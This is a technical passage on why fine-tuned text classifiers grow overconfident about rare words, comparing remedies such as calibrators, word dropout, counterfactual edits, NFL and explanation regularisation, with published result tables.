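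Across four pretrained models and four datasets, CUE always had a lower ECE than ordinary fine-tuning, and it had or tied for the lowest ECE of all the methods in 13 of the 16 comparisons. But the researchers didn't compare it with temperature scaling. CUE raises entropy for texts in general, so a single well-chosen temperature might have achieved much of the same improvement.

Their examples suggest that unusual language can lower a classifier's confidence. In a comment about moderators with "itchy trigger fingers", BERT's confidence rose when the researchers replaced the phrase with more common words with the same meaning. In another example, BERT's tokenizer split "beloved" into three pieces, and the model predicted joy instead of love with 0.51 confidence. CUE lowered that confidence to 0.43.

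In all nine published examples, BERT made a mistake with confidence between 0.28 and 0.64. CUE reduced confidence that was already fairly low, so the examples are little evidence of what it would do when a word such as "lighthouse" causes a mistake made with 95% confidence.

*Calibration Meets Explanation* (Li, Hu and Chen, 2022) uses explanations during training to lower the model's confidence when no token has a high attribution for any label. This method reduced calibration error in all the paper's tests, on six datasets with two pretrained models, and adding temperature scaling reduced it further. It would probably not correct an overconfident prediction based on one rare word, because that word would have a high attribution.

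### Predicting mistakes from explanations

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether the first was right. It needs only the first model's outputs and a few hundred labelled examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Use LIME or SHAP to give every token in a text an attribution.
2. Sort the tokens by properties such as part of speech, which half of the input they are in, and whether they occur in both halves.
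3. Add up the attributions for each property. One total might be the attribution to proper nouns in the question.
4. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from these totals whether the model's answer is correct. Its output replaces the model's confidence.

The tests used RoBERTa models on a different kind of data from their training set, with 500 examples to train each calibrator. For question answering, the score is the area under a curve that plots answer quality against the share of questions answered, with the most confident answers included first. The other two tasks use plain accuracy.

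| New data | Model's own confidence | Calibrator without attributions | Calibrator with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv (questions with a misleading sentence added) | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions with several steps) | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 57.0% | 71.8% | 73.6% |

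Attributions helped most on SQuAD-Adv, where the mistakes had a common cause that attributions could reveal. When the model answered only the highest-scoring quarter of questions, answer quality rose from 72.4 to 92.3. On the two classification tasks, nearly all the gain came from the other features, and attributions added only one or two points.

Unlike temperature scaling, a calibrator like Ye and Durrett's can treat two equally confident predictions differently. They didn't include word frequency among the properties it uses, but it would be easy to add. The developer could total the attribution to words that occur fewer than six times in the fine-tuning data, and the random forest could learn whether a high total tends to go with mistakes. Finding enough examples would be harder. If 3% of predictions depend on such words, a random sample of 500 contains only about 15, so the developer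 would have to seek out more. Running LIME on every text also takes a lot of computation.

Adding up attributions by category loses information about individual words, since "lighthouse" and "windmill" both count only as nouns. *CATfOOD* (2023) addresses this by adding features computed from the vectors of the most important tokens to the calibrator's input. It also tests explanation methods based on gradients and attention.

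### Calibrating newer language models

Fine-tuned language models can be very badly calibrated. *ExPO-HM* (2025) measured the calibration of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, when it had to write an explanation and then decide whether a meme was hateful. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.525 without fine-tuning, 0.486 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.394 after standard reinforcement learning.

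The paper's own method adds a reward for confident correct decisions and a penalty for confident wrong ones. It lowered the Brier score to 0.283, compared with 0.590 without fine-tuning and 0.534 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Confidence here is the probability of the final answer given the explanation the model has just written. An explanation usually commits the model to an answer, so this probability may mostly measure whether the answer agrees with the explanation. If the model misread an unfamiliar slang term in its explanation, its confidence in the final answer could still be high. The published results don't separate memes with rare words from the rest.

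### Replacing words with UNK

Word dropout replaces random words in the training texts with UNK, choosing different words on each pass through the data. This teaches the model to classify texts with words missing, and it trains UNK's vector even if the original data contains no unknown words.

Word dropout does little to remove a chance link between a word and a label, because the remaining occurrences all have the same label. In the penalized logistic regression described earlier, a word seen three times under one label gave a confidence of 71% on its own. If dropout hides the word 20% of the time, it has about 2.4 effective occurrences, and the confidence falls only to about 68%.

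Like training on incomplete texts, dropout can strengthen the link by hiding words such as "dull" that would otherwise explain the label. Some versions avoid this by replacing a word that occurs n times with probability α/(n + α), so frequent words such as "dull" almost always stay in the text. With α = 0.25, the probability is 20% for a word that occurs once, 8% for one that occurs three times and 0.025% for one that occurs 1,000 times.

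In the closest experiments, Feng and colleagues trained models on randomly shortened texts, and Hase and colleagues trained models on incomplete ones. Neither group checked whether the models relied less on rare words.

### Adding rarer synonyms

A developer can also make useful rare words more common in the training data. Replacing "boring" with "soporific" in 20 training reviews would raise the number of reviews containing "soporific" from six to 26, giving the model much better evidence of what the word means. FGWS does the opposite, replacing rare words with common ones when the classifier is already in use.

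The main risk of adding sentences with substituted synonyms to the training data is that a bad synonym can change a sentence's meaning. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples for Alleviating Pathology of Language Model*, used the PWWS attack to alter film reviews. In one sentence, it changed an "amazing" performance to an "awful" one. If a developer added that sentence to the training data with its original label, the model would learn that "awful" can signal a positive review.

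Their own method instead treats the altered texts as signs of where the boundary between the labels lies, and trains the model to keep each original text away from its altered version. The researchers intend this to make explanations more faithful, and leave robustness to future work. The method could be counterproductive for a developer who wants the model to treat a rare synonym like the common word.

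### Placing the same word under the other label

To weaken a word's link to a label, the added texts have to contain the word and have the other label. Adding texts without the word does little, as the backdoor experiments suggested. The table uses the same logistic regression to show how quickly adding positive reviews that contain a word weakens its link to the negative label, when the word was first seen in three negative reviews.

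| Positive reviews added with the word | Share of its reviews that are negative | Coefficient | Probability of "negative" from the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.88 | 71% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.51 | 62% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.22 | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Three texts are enough to remove the link between the word and its label, whereas balancing "nobody" across SNLI's three labels would take about 4,700 extra sentence pairs. But the IMDb training reviews contain tens of thousands of words that occur under only one label, so a developer couldn't write new reviews for each one separately.

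Counterfactual edits deal with many words at once. An editor changes a text just enough to reverse its label, for example by turning "the lighthouse scenes are dull" into "the lighthouse scenes are gripping". If the training data includes both versions, every word the editor left alone occurs equally often under each label, so the editor doesn't need to know that "lighthouse" was a problem. "Soporific" would usually keep its link to the negative label, because the editor would have to replace or negate it to make the review positive.

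The edits can introduce new links, though. If an editor often replaces negative adjectives with "gripping", that word becomes a stronger sign of a positive review than it should be. Language models that write the edits may also overuse certain words, as they did when writing SNLI hypotheses. *CATfOOD* trains on counterfactual texts to improve accuracy and calibration on new kinds of data, a broader goal than removing links to rare words.

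### Keeping words near their pretrained meaning

Fine-tuning can change how a model represents a word. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) shows this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that "book" went with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones. The nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "flawed" and "disappointing" afterwards. In a similar experiment with toxic comments, "people" moved close to insults.

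The remedy, NFL (short for "doN't Forget your Language"), limits how far fine-tuning can move the model from its pretrained state. The researchers tested four versions. The first freezes the pretrained model and trains only a classifier on top. The second keeps each token's output vector close to its original direction. The third penalises changes to the model's parameters, which resembles weight decay but pulls them towards their pretrained values instead of zero. The fourth, prompt tuning, freezes the model and trains extra vectors that the model receives along with the text.

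The table gives accuracy on test data with the same skew as the training data and on unskewed texts that all contain one of the chosen words.

| Training method | Amazon, skewed | Amazon, unskewed | Toxicity, skewed | Toxicity, unskewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| NFL, frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| NFL, similar output vectors | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
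| NFL, similar parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| NFL, prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unskewed data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The gains are large, and the developer doesn't need to know which words are misleading. Freezing the model works less well than some of the other versions. Even if the vector for "movie" never changes, the classifier on top can still learn to treat the word as negative.

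The researchers chose these words partly because they are frequent, so the main experiment doesn't test rare ones. A more relevant example is "spielberg" in SST-2, whose neighbours changed during ordinary fine-tuning from words such as "spiegel", "rosenberg" and "goldberg" to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". NFL should limit such changes. But the original neighbours mostly have similar spellings, which suggests that the model's vector for the isolated name captured little about the director. Keeping a word near its pretrained position is more useful when that position reflects the word's meaning.

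### Training a model to give the right explanation

Explanation regularisation uses texts in which people have marked the words that justify the label, known as a rationale. It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss is high when the model's attributions differ from the rationale. An annotator would mark "soporific" but not "lighthouse", so the loss seems ideal for separating them.

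Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found that earlier work had overstated how much explanation regularisation changes what models rely on. They trained a version of RoBERTa on SST-2 with 15 random seeds. In one set of runs, they guided the top layer's attention weights towards the rationales. They checked the result with attribution methods they had not used in training.

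The table shows how well each method separated the marked words from the others, on a scale where random scoring would give 50. ALTI and DecompX both trace information through the model's layers.

| Training | Top-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Guided attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Guided attention rollout, with a strict limit on the explanation loss | 63.2 | 87.9 | 81.3 |

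Guiding the top layer made its attention look much more like the human rationales, but the other scores barely changed. The model could reduce the explanation loss by changing the top layer while still using unmarked words in the layers below. A developer who checked only the guided attention would have thought the training had worked.

The last row uses attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers and is harder to satisfy with a superficial change. With a strict limit on the explanation loss, the model seemed to rely more on the marked words, but its F1 score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST-2 and from 91.2 to 89.2 on IMDb.

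The model with guided top-layer attention, by contrast, did slightly better on other datasets than the ordinarily trained model, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Much of this gain came from fewer bad training runs. The model's reliance on the marked words had hardly changed, so Ferreira and colleagues conclude that this reliance doesn't seem to explain the gain.

They tested one pretrained model, only on sentiment, and didn't look at word frequency. Rare words make the problem harder in one respect, because a word that appears in only three training texts adds very little to the average explanation loss. The model can therefore bring that loss close to its minimum and still misuse the word.

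### When the rare word is good evidence

The word "nephropathy" may appear in three of a medical classifier's training texts, all about kidney disease, and a new slur may appear in three of a toxicity classifier's training comments, all toxic. Word counts alone can't distinguish these informative words from words that appeared with a label by chance. A remedy that suppresses every word this rare will cause the classifier to mislabel some texts it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

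Automatic methods for finding misleading words can also flag many legitimate clues. The NFL researchers flagged the words whose neighbours had changed most during fine-tuning, then asked people whether each one was unrelated to the label. People judged 40% to 53% of the top 50 words for each dataset to be misleading, so masking the whole list would have removed about as many legitimate clues as shortcuts.

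NFL could also cause problems with new words. A slur that came into use after pretraining has no useful pretrained meaning to preserve, so the model has to learn it during fine-tuning. In the toxicity experiment, the frozen model reached only 75.3% on the skewed test data, about ten points below a model fine-tuned on unskewed data. The researchers didn't test new slurs, but this gap shows that too strict a limit can stop a model from learning what it needs.

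How much confidence a rare word deserves depends on how many rare words in the dataset are genuine clues. Suppose that a genuine clue occurs under its own label 95% of the time, that other words are split evenly between two labels, and that nobody knows which kind a particular word is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the next text with the word will have the same label as all the earlier ones:

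| Occurrences so far, all under one label | If 10% of rare words are genuine clues | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 70% |
| 3 | 62% | 85% |
| 6 | 83% | 93% |
| 10 | 94% | 95% |

A word seen three times may justify little more than 60% confidence in a collection of film reviews, where most rare words are names and topics, but 85% in a dataset of insults. In both cases, it would be wrong to ignore the word completely or to assign it 95% confidence.

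A developer can estimate how far a model should trust rare words in a particular dataset without deciding which words genuinely predict a label. They would take all the words that occur three times in training, always under the same label, find held-out texts that contain them, and count how often those texts have the label the word had in training. They would then repeat this for other frequencies. Because the estimate is an average, it would still give too little weight to a new slur and too much to a word linked to its label by chance.

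For important decisions, the developer could send texts to a human reviewer when the prediction depends heavily on a word that rarely appears in the training data. The texts the reviewer labels would then become new training examples containing that word. After a few more examples, a word associated with toxicity only by chance would probably start to appear in non-toxic comments, while a real slur would keep appearing in toxic ones.
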